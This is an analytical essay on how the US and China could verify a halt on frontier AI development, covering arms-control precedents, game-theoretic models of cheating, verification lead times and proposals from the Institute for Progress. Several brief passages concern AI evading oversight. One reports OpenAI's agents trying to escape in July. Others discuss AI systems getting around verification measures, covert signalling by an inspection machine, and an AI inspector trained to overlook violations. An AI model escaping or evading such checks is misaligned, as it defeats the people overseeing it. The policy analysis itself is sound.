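The inspectors' machine could still leak a little information by deliberately rejecting correct records as a signal. In 300 checks it could send at most 300 bits. That is far too little to steal a two-terabyte model, which contains 16 trillion bits, but enough to answer some well-chosen questions about how the model works. A bigger practical difficulty is that rounding differences, which already complicate re-running, would probably be larger between a Chinese chip and an Nvidia one.

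### Why arms control is rare

The difficulty of protecting secrets may explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons. The risk of cheating does not seem enough to explain it, since a state can always let in more inspectors to prove it is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to do this because the same openness can help an opponent defeat them.

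They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving aside how much the states discount the future, cheating does not pay if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying.

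Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring must then have at least a 33 per cent chance of exposing the effort if G, the value of success, is 50, and a 78 per cent chance if G is 90. A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI has a large G, so its rivals would demand very close monitoring. A complete ban also needs closer monitoring than a limit, because a little cheating changes the balance more when everyone else has nothing.

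That gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. A good information barrier would be very valuable because, in the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

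Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The INF Treaty became possible once negotiators narrowed the inspections and found a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

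Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would expose the regime to its enemies. The worry was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Most of the obstruction they examine concerned his palaces and the security service that protected him. This fear explains Iraq's obstruction in the later 1990s better than in the first years of inspections, when Iraq also had a biological weapons programme to hide.

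These cases show that fear of exposure can block an agreement, though not how often it is the main obstacle. They also suggest that an agreement on AI would be difficult, because companies and the armed forces may share a data centre. Even a list of a country's largest data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that helps a state monitor an agreement may also help it spy, which can make agreement harder. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the problems of verification in AI make one another worse.

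Daley considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Even bare confirmations that a site was complying could reveal a lot if a rival collected enough of them. Their timing might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in them might show how reliable a country's chips are. The rival could combine the confirmations with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, or store them until it had a better AI system to analyse them.

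A government that feared this would hand over less data. The other side would then be less sure of its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more, making the first government more fearful. A better analysis tool might help inspectors detect cheating but also lead the inspected state to share less data.

Daley gives no evidence of how strong this cycle would be. The opposite happened in the INF talks, where a narrower method reduced both governments' fears. The argument still shows that engineers should measure what a device leaks as carefully as what it detects. Daley wants inspected states to be able to audit what inspectors collect and keep. He also wants testers to find out what a device reveals when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work that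 measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that work did not test a whole system against a hostile state.

### Would the secrets be worth protecting?

Protecting secrets would matter less if inspectors could learn little that rivals did not already know. Choussat and Khoja defend whole-lab inspection partly because they think spies and departing employees already give away most of what AI companies know. Secret methods also go out of date. If efficiency triples every year, a secret that cuts the cost of training to a third is worth about one year of ordinary progress.

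Some evidence supports the claim that secrets leak. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in "malicious campaigns" in September 2026. China called the accusation groundless. Even if the accusation is true, distillation copies only some of what a model can do and doesn't reveal its weights or the code that trained it. The American reaction also suggests that a government that knows its secrets are leaking can still be determined to stop the leaks.

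If most secrets have already leaked, a rival learns less from an inspector, and in Coe and Vaynman's terms a state can safely be more open. This is a good reason not to let companies veto inspections just by calling everything a trade secret. But the argument applies mainly to ideas that staff discuss every day, because complete model weights are harder to steal, and military uses or weaknesses in a site's defences may stay sensitive for years.

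Secrets could also stay useful for longer during a halt. They soon go out of date now because rivals keep making their own discoveries. If research stopped, the best training method on the day of the halt might still be the best one three years later, and a hidden project would benefit from it the whole time. Inspectors would therefore have to protect secrets more carefully during a halt than during a race.

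### Developing the equipment together

The Trilateral Initiative and the UK-Norway Initiative both concluded that the parties should develop their instruments together. Some Chinese and Western researchers now want to explore this for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. It also says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

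Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They then divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which they regard as complementary. Going by the names, oversight probably covers inspections and interviews, proof covers signed records and re-running, and infrastructure covers controls built into chips or data centres. Oversight depends most on what people are allowed to see, while the other two depend more on equipment that both sides trust.

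The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on what to work on, but it does not commit either government to anything. It also does not mean that the two countries are ready to share chip designs, which they would have to do to check each other's hardware properly. American and Russian weapons scientists cooperated on AVNG, but it was much simpler than a modern AI chip, and neither country was trying to stop the other from getting the parts.

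Joint testing would show both governments what a device could detect and what it leaked. Daley suggests that they agree in advance on which attacks to test, have independent teams repeat the tests, and let a trusted panel handle the most sensitive results. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which began testing methods for verifying a nuclear test ban long before there was a treaty, but that work took two decades. Each government would probably also test the equipment in private, as the United States and Russia planned to do with the IAEA's instruments. A government that found a way to fool the device would have a reason not to tell the other.

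## The time needed against the time available

The scientists who prepared for a nuclear test ban could spend two decades on their methods because nobody needed the results within weeks. In an AI crisis, governments would have to start with whatever methods they could use immediately and maintain the halt until better ones were ready. Their chances of sustaining it would depend on how long the better methods take to build and how quickly a government must react if the other side cheats in the meantime.

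### How long each method takes to build

Scher and Thiergart give the widest set of lead-time estimates, which they call rough. They assume that governments badly want an agreement and that a cheater would have a state's resources.

The estimate that a secure enclosure would take under two years to design and test dates from November 2024. A project that began then would be finishing its tests about now, but the two years count only from when work starts. According to the project page of *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo has graded the 17 engineering tasks needed for its combination of taps and re-running. Only four were active, and nearly all the others had not started or were not on track. Amodo traces the field of AI verification to a paper that appeared a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. More than six years later, IFP still lists hardware for testing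 verification methods among the things to build.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, puts the time to develop Plan A's verification technology at one to two years. Harack rates whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. He rates rules on what data centres compute "no" today and "yes" after five years, though he suggests that "a few years" might be enough. He rates an agreement to detect AI emergencies and respond to them "no" today and only "maybe" after five years.

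*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that, with one year's notice, governments could securely remove the fast cables between server racks and limit the data going in and out of each rack with added devices. They could probably also have secure ways to re-run samples and to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of a machine's computing or memory. Regularly wiping the machines' memory might be impractical. The post first concluded that none of the stronger measures was obviously feasible at short notice, but a later note is more optimistic and expects someone to build prototypes of some of them within a few months.

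Money is probably not the main cause of delay. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cost of its first verification hardware in the single-digit billions.

Some of the slowest steps need no new technology. Negotiators must define an AI chip and decide what research to forbid. Each country must give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter private companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass the law that let inspectors into American companies until October 1998. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for imagining a president who can rapidly compel AI companies to cooperate, reorganise the country's computing and negotiate mutual inspections. A frightened Congress might act faster than it did in 1998, but companies could still challenge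 the inspections in court.

Nobody seems to have published lead times for these steps, so the last four rows of the table use precedents.

| Method or step | What must exist first | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Access to known sites | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whole-lab inspection | Access to companies; people who can read the records | "Rapidly", with no figure | Choussat and Khoja |
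| Register of existing chips | Records from factories, sellers and owners | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Removing fast cables or limiting data flows | Access; simple devices | Up to 1 year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Re-running samples | Complete records; trusted machines | Probably up to 1 year for an imperfect version | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
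| Plan A's verification technology | Research and testing | 1–2 years | *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* |
| Secure enclosures on existing chips | A design that both sides accept | Under 2 years to design and test, then manufacture and installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a mutually trusted data centre | Both of these | "A few years"; "yes" after five | Harack |
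| New chips with stronger security | New designs; factory capacity | At least 2 years to develop; a few years with installation | Scher and Thiergart; UN Scientific Advisory Board |
| Inference-only chips | New designs; replacement of old chips | Years; work must start early | Scher and Thiergart |
| Agreed definitions | Negotiations | 57 days from Iran's interim deal to the start of inspections, for a much better understood technology | Precedent |
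| Legal access to companies | National law or emergency powers | 18 months for the US chemical weapons law | Precedent |
| Recruiting and clearing inspectors | An organisation to employ them | 67 days to the first chemical inspection in Iraq | Precedent |
| First declarations | A list of what to declare | 15 days allowed for Iraq, whose declaration was false | Precedent |

### Which steps have to wait for others

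Much of this work could happen at the same time. While negotiators argued over definitions, companies could list their chips, governments could recruit inspectors, and chip factories could collect their production records. Engineers could design monitoring devices without knowing where all the chips were.

Inspections require a fairly short sequence of steps. Governments have to agree on what to declare before anyone can declare it, and inspectors need the declaration and a right of entry before they can check it. With strong political backing, this might take weeks for a list of the largest data centres. Smaller sites and resold chips would take longer.

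New equipment requires a much longer series of steps. The two governments must agree on what a device may report, engineers must build it, and each government must test it. If a test reveals a serious flaw, the engineers must revise the design and both governments must test it again. Factories can produce the device in large numbers only after this testing, and installers need to know where the chips are. Hiring more people would speed up manufacturing and installation more than it would speed up the search for a design that two rivals trust.

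Installation alone could take a long time. If each of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents needed its own enclosure, installers would have to fit 60,000 a day to finish in a year. If the stock doubled every year during two years of design work, that would rise to 240,000 a day. The actual numbers would be lower, because many newer chips count as more than one H100. Stopping chip production at the start of a halt would keep the number of chips to enclose from growing.

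Governments could also keep chips switched off until monitoring equipment arrived. A delay would then deprive people of AI services for longer, but it would not leave working chips unmonitored. This is probably the best way to deal with a long lead time.

Collecting evidence before it can be evaluated could also save time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, separates the two steps. Operators could therefore start handing over digital fingerprints of their records early in a halt, and trusted machines could check samples of the records once the machines were ready. However, a check in month 20 might prove that a company cheated in month three but would come too late to stop it.

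Under Plan A, the verification technology might not be ready when the pause begins. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their compute, then pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips do only inference, and then negotiate for a long time. If the verification technology takes one to two years to develop, someone has to start on it well before the declarations. Otherwise the pause would have to begin with switched-off chips and human inspectors.

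### The condition a halt must meet

Verification prevents a successful breakout only if

detection + confirmation + decision + response < response window

Detection lasts from the start of the violation until somebody notices a sign of it. Confirmation means ruling out innocent explanations, such as a clerical error. Governments then have to decide on a response, such as restarting their own research, cutting off chip supplies or threatening force, and the response has to take effect.

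Better sensors shorten only the first of these steps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan describes in detail how to make computing visible but includes no decision procedures. Without such procedures, governments could lose weeks arguing over whether a violation had happened and who should respond.

If inspectors reconcile a country's chip records every three months, they could take up to three months to notice missing chips. If confirmation, decision and response then take a month each, the whole process takes up to six months. With monthly checks and two weeks for each of the other steps, it takes up to two and a half months.

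| Breakout | Approximate duration | Would six months be quick enough? | Would two and a half months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a dangerous model that already exists | Hours or days | No | No |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations on 330,000 hidden H100-equivalents | 9 days | No | No |
| A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's | Four to six months, by Fithian's estimate | Barely, at best | Yes |

A finished model does not by itself give a country a decisive lead, so the time available to respond would be somewhat longer than the training run. But even if inspectors noticed a nine-day run immediately, the faster process would take another six weeks. Verifiers would have to make short breakouts impossible or slower, for example by switching chips off or reducing the number of chips they cannot account for.

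### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models how the response window changes during a pause. The model has two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

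If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's main example, which also lets the follower's research accelerate, δ is 10.6 per cent. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but contributes less later, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

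Now suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same. But quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme could work twice as fast for each year it waited before starting, and the follower would need less and less time to close the gap.

The leader must therefore discover the violation and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. A rule requiring inspectors to detect any violation within a year would be barely adequate if the follower started cheating on the first day. If the follower started in month 12, it would catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who detected the violation after ten months would be too late even though they had met the rule.

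Gan then calculates when a country would gain by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because both then race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

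In the model, discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors need twice the discovery rate to have the same chance.

Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing and pays 27*m* for monitoring at rate *m*, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. The shortest window that works, which Gan calls the critical window, is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

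| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a breakout exceeds the agreement's value to either country, since both would get a value of 1.0 from racing.

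Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation worthwhile through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, before a new breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.79 months, which rules out cooperation from the start because the follower needs only 12.

The last workable date also comes earlier if the leader is slow to respond. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

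### What the dates depend on

These dates illustrate how the model works and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as examples, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival or on strategic control. The model leaves out the loss of security from openness that Coe and Vaynman describe.

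The last workable date is especially sensitive to growth in computing power. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If computing power did not grow at all, the window in Gan's model would not shrink. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of that plan's writers, argues that building more computing power is good when countries coordinate, provided they also prepare for the agreement to break down. That may suit a long agreement with strong inspections, but for an emergency halt with weak inspections, Gan's model gives a good reason to stop chip production as well.

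The dates also depend on how far ahead the leader is. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind in capability, it catches up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. At the original monitoring cost, no agreement would work between them. If the two are equal in capability as well, the result depends on how big a lead is decisive. A country that needs a 12-month lead from a breakout can be deterred until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation never works.

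Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6, if it restarts on schedule. The model therefore applies best if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

Fear of AI can weaken deterrence. Gan's main example assumes a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80 per cent chance that follows from the scenario's own assumptions, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the leader's threat to race more believable, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only between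 months 6.1 and 10.4. Governments that agreed to a halt out of fear would therefore need a way to punish cheating other than restarting their own research.

Deterrence is also a low standard in this model. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, a government that tried anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. To have a 90 per cent chance on the first day, inspectors would need 0.192 discoveries a month. By Gan's figures, each country would then lose about 5.2 points, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Leaders who believed that one breakout could be catastrophic might accept that loss, but they would also value the agreement more than the example assumes.

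In the model, governments can buy as much monitoring as they want from the first day, which real governments could not do. If better equipment took two years to arrive, the discovery rate needed would have roughly doubled by then, and the last workable date in the main example would have passed five months before the equipment arrived. Equipment that halved the cost of monitoring could save the agreement only if it was working by about month 19. Gan finds that, even without new equipment, the last workable date moves to month 25.5 if both countries also commit to doing the same safety research and can verify it, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

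### How far AI could advance in the meantime

Lead times also matter before an agreement begins, because nothing restrains AI development until then. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In mid-2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double three to nine times during a lead time of one to three years, making the tasks 8 to 512 times as long.

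For example, if AI systems can initially complete a task that takes a person 16 hours, a year later they could complete one that takes 128 hours, or about three working weeks. After three years, they could complete one that takes about four working years. Inspectors might then receive equipment designed for research done mostly by people.

The measure is a weak guide over such long periods. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there. The tasks are mostly technical work with clear results, and a model that completes a task half the time is not dependable at it. The rate is also uncertain. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but 196 days since 2019. The slower rate would give about two to six doublings. An effective halt would also slow or stop the trend, so the comparison applies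 to years of preparation before a halt, or to a secret project that continues during one.

### Is verification ready now?

Choussat and Khoja say that verification could start as soon as politicians want it, while Harack says that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today. Part of this disagreement comes from their assumptions rather than their views of the technology. Harack deliberately assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI, and that an agreement may have to cover even their most sensitive work without exposing it. He also assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Choussat and Khoja assume that both governments will let inspectors read almost everything, and that records of chip production will reveal any large hidden project.

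The choice between them therefore depends mainly on how much secrecy governments would give up in a crisis. A reader of Choussat and Khoja's article on the forum LessWrong objected that inspectors would never see classified sites, because national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. Choussat and Khoja replied by relying on the threat of sabotage, which two nuclear powers would have good reason to avoid at the start of a halt. A halt would probably fail if it required governments to open every military data centre to inspectors in the first weeks.

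Inspectors could still do useful work in those weeks. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states can verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power there is and how it is divided between training and inference. The amount is much easier to confirm than the division. The entries below are judgements based on the available methods, assuming that both governments admit inspectors to the sites they declare.

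| Rule | What inspectors could do in the first weeks | Confidence | How long the first methods might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites stay off | Seal servers, install cameras and meter the power | High | As long as access lasts and countries accept the cost |
| No large training runs at sites that keep working | Read job records, question staff and compare the records with power use | Moderate for very large runs; low for small ones | Months, perhaps a year or two |
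| No capability research at declared companies | Follow the largest projects and search internal records | Moderate for large projects; low for small ones | Uncertain; depends on finding enough qualified inspectors |
| No large hidden sites | Compare declarations with sales records and intelligence | Low at first | Should improve during the first year, then weaken if algorithms get more efficient |
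| No small secret research teams | Rely mainly on informants and intelligence | Very low | No reliable method is close |

Choussat and Khoja are right that inspectors could start without new inventions, and their methods would probably catch a careless or very large violation at a declared company. Their claim that joint inspections could be enough for many years is much less certain. They give no schedule and don't estimate how much cheating inspectors would miss. A state that prepared carefully could move its project elsewhere before inspectors arrived, and the first chip counts would be too rough to reveal the move.

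*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a way to connect the two positions. If quick technical measures took a year to put in place and held for another year, engineers would have two years to develop stronger ones. During the first year, human inspectors would have to verify compliance, or the chips would have to stay off. The post expresses doubt that this would work if AI systems were already speeding up research dramatically, because those systems might find ways around the quick measures before the stronger ones were ready.

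A strict halt would be quicker to verify than a lenient one. Inspectors could confirm within weeks that most chips in large declared data centres were off. Verifying a halt that let those chips keep serving customers would require methods that take roughly a year to build, or probably several years if governments also wanted to protect the companies' secrets. Governments could therefore shut down the largest sites almost completely at first and reopen them as the verification equipment arrived, but the pressure to reopen too early would grow with each month of lost services.

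## What would have to be built in advance

What governments prepare before a halt would mostly determine how long the largest data centres have to stay closed. Seven preparations seem worth starting in advance because of the long lead times. Most of the proposals and all the cost figures below come from IFP, which published 23 recommendations in August 2026, mainly for the US government. Many of them give a leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for AI expertise and testing.

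| Preparation | What it would give a halt | Who could do it | Cost figure from IFP | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of existing chips and new sales | A total to compare with declarations | US Commerce Department and chipmakers; China for its own chips | None | Identity checks on some buyers |
| Tested monitoring equipment in stock | Evidence about working chips much sooner | A consortium of government and industry | Tens of millions of dollars for a prototyping cluster | Small pilots |
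| Data centre built to be verifiable | A complete design that others can copy | AI and cloud companies, with government testers | None | Proposal |
| Protection of model weights | Less risk of a breakout with a stolen model | AI companies, CAISI and intelligence agencies | $37–50 million for a trial facility; $277–345 million for a larger one | Guidelines from RAND |
| Trained inspectors | People who can start on the first day | National AI institutes | At least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work | About 50 verification specialists worldwide |
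| Draft definitions and access rules | Shorter negotiations | Governments and legislatures | None | MIRI's draft treaty |
| Joint US-Chinese trial | Equipment that both sides have tested | Both governments, or research institutes with their consent | None | Proposals by researchers |

### Records, people and rules

Sales records are the most urgent item, because nobody can fully reconstruct them later. If the world's AI computing power doubled each year, slightly slower than Plan A assumes, and no chips wore out, a register of new sales alone would cover half of all computing power after one year and three quarters after two.

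IFP wants the Commerce Department to build the register from chipmakers' customer records. This works best if American companies make nearly all AI chips, which IFP hopes to ensure through tighter controls on chipmaking machines. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. As they catch up, American sales records will cover less of China's stock, so China would have to keep a register too.

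The register would also have to show who rents the chips. The White House claims that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls China's best model, on Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. A register that listed only owners would not connect those chips with China. American companies also use a lot of computing power abroad, so IFP recommends that other countries with national AI institutes help prepare verification.

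Model weights need protection before a halt because a stolen model allows the fastest kind of breakout. According to IFP, AI companies currently cannot stop well-resourced, state-backed attackers from stealing weights. IFP wants government guidelines for reaching the two highest levels on RAND's five-level security scale, and a trial cluster that could house a company's especially sensitive model. Researchers could also use the cluster to test models that might try to escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

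Training inspectors would take longer than hiring them. IFP writes that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. It proposes giving CAISI 184 staff and posting some of them inside the leading AI companies, where they would learn how those companies organise their research and use their models internally. That is much of what an inspector needs to know. China would need a similar group, since it would be unlikely to rely on American inspectors to check American companies.

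Governments could also agree on some of the wording in advance. IFP asks CAISI to write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress. The guidelines would specify the details of IFP's version of pacing, such as the risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and the plans for moving researchers and chips. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now, and thinks their main value is in the planning itself.

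The guidelines would be a useful start on treaty definitions, but they would not be enough, because a Chinese inspector can't rely on asking a company how risky its research is, as an American official can. The inspector needs a rule whose violation shows up in records or measurements. Legislatures could shorten another delay by passing laws that give inspectors access but take effect only if an agreement does.

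### The Institute for Progress proposals for equipment

When IFP published its report, no organisation was responsible for having verification technology ready if governments suddenly needed it. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI and industry would lead together. It would decide which facts about AI work to verify and by when, then plan and fund the research to meet those dates. It would also advise diplomats on what the equipment could do.

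Philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, but IFP gives three reasons for involving it. Competing AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. Officials know better than engineers which facts an international agreement would have to cover. And governments would trust equipment more if one of them had been involved from the start.

AIVEC would support work on power meters, security features in chips and re-running samples. IFP also raises the possibility of an AI inspector that would read one side's secret records, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. This would extend the information barrier from radiation measurements to documents and code. Both sides would have to trust the inspector. It would need to be far more reliable than the AI systems METR used at OpenAI, and each government would have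 to be sure that the other had not trained it to overlook something.

**Hardware testbeds.** To test verification equipment, engineers need machines that they can open, tamper with and sometimes break. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. AIVEC would ask AI and cloud companies to donate hardware and would share it among researchers in government, industry and non-profit organisations. Of IFP's proposals for equipment, this one could probably show results soonest, because it removes an obstacle for existing teams.

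**Prizes.** Small competitions would suit problems with a clear test of success. IFP suggests prizes for identifying what kind of work a machine is doing from measurements taken outside it, and for speeding up cryptographic proofs, which show mathematically that a computation ran as declared. The organisers would pay only for a solution that worked. A 2010 law already allows US agencies to run such competitions with private money.

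IFP also describes a larger contest, in which teams would try to cheat one another:

1. AI companies and governments describe agreements that they might want in future.
2. Teams propose verification systems, and judges choose the best ones.
3. Each team gets a real cluster that uses less than one megawatt, enough for up to about 700 H100s, and runs ordinary AI work on it.
4. The teams make mock agreements about how they will use their clusters.
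5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that prove someone else broke one.

This would be a much better test than a demonstration by the equipment's own designers. But a contest between clusters of 700 chips cannot show whether anyone would find a hidden site. A government that knew a good way to cheat would also have little reason to reveal it for a prize.

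**A verifiable data centre.** Devices that work on their own may interfere with each other or slow a data centre down too much when combined. AIVEC would therefore coordinate a pilot data centre that used them together, while US intelligence agencies and other experts looked for ways to evade the checks. IFP expects that it will take a series of pilots to produce a complete one. Governments would learn from the pilots how much the checks cost and how much computing they leave unexplained. They would need to know both before letting any large site stay open during a halt.

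**DARPA and NSF programmes.** DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, would build complete prototypes, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. IFP wants both to work alongside AIVEC because it thinks the problem is urgent enough to justify several attempts at once. It cites Project VELA as a precedent and describes it as a way to verify the 1963 test ban. But VELA began before that treaty, which makes it a better precedent for preparing early than IFP's description suggests.

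**Unilateral monitoring.** IFP recognises that governments may make a deal before the verification equipment is ready. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking with intercepted messages, informants, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip supplies. IFP wants US agencies to start looking now for China's large stocks of computing power and finding out how China uses them. It also wants the agencies' specialists on Chinese technology to work in one joint organisation with access to all relevant raw intelligence. The United States could do this without anyone's permission, but it would not help convince China that the United States was complying.

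IFP's recommendations would produce prototypes and a pilot site, but not a stock of devices ready to install. Suppose governments wanted a power meter for every rack at twenty sites with 100,000 chips each. With eight chips in a server and four servers in a rack, they would need 62,500 meters. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, the meters would cost about $63 million. Governments could safely buy simple devices such as meters, seals and cameras early. For secure enclosures or network taps, it would probably be wiser to keep a tested design and a contract with a factory, since a flaw discovered later could make a whole stockpile useless.

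### What governments have done since August

It is unclear whether any US agency has started work on the consortium, the testbeds or the prizes. The government's most visible steps have been in export controls and diplomacy.

On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. IFP had asked for this rental gap to be closed, and enforcing the restriction should give officials a reason to find out who is renting large numbers of chips. The restriction also added to the tension with China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides cannot resolve the dispute.

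Several bills before Congress in August would help with verification, though none would create an inspectorate. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to support location checks that protect privacy. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would better protect employees who report dangers. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again, and Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

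### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at a follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

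The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing these talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trade negotiators took up the subject in September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they agreed that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would establish an AI dialogue, and held a first session that month.

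Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement on 26 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two countries would hold the next round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements on the agreement. The statements promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but do not mention declarations, inspections or any other way for either side to check what the other does.

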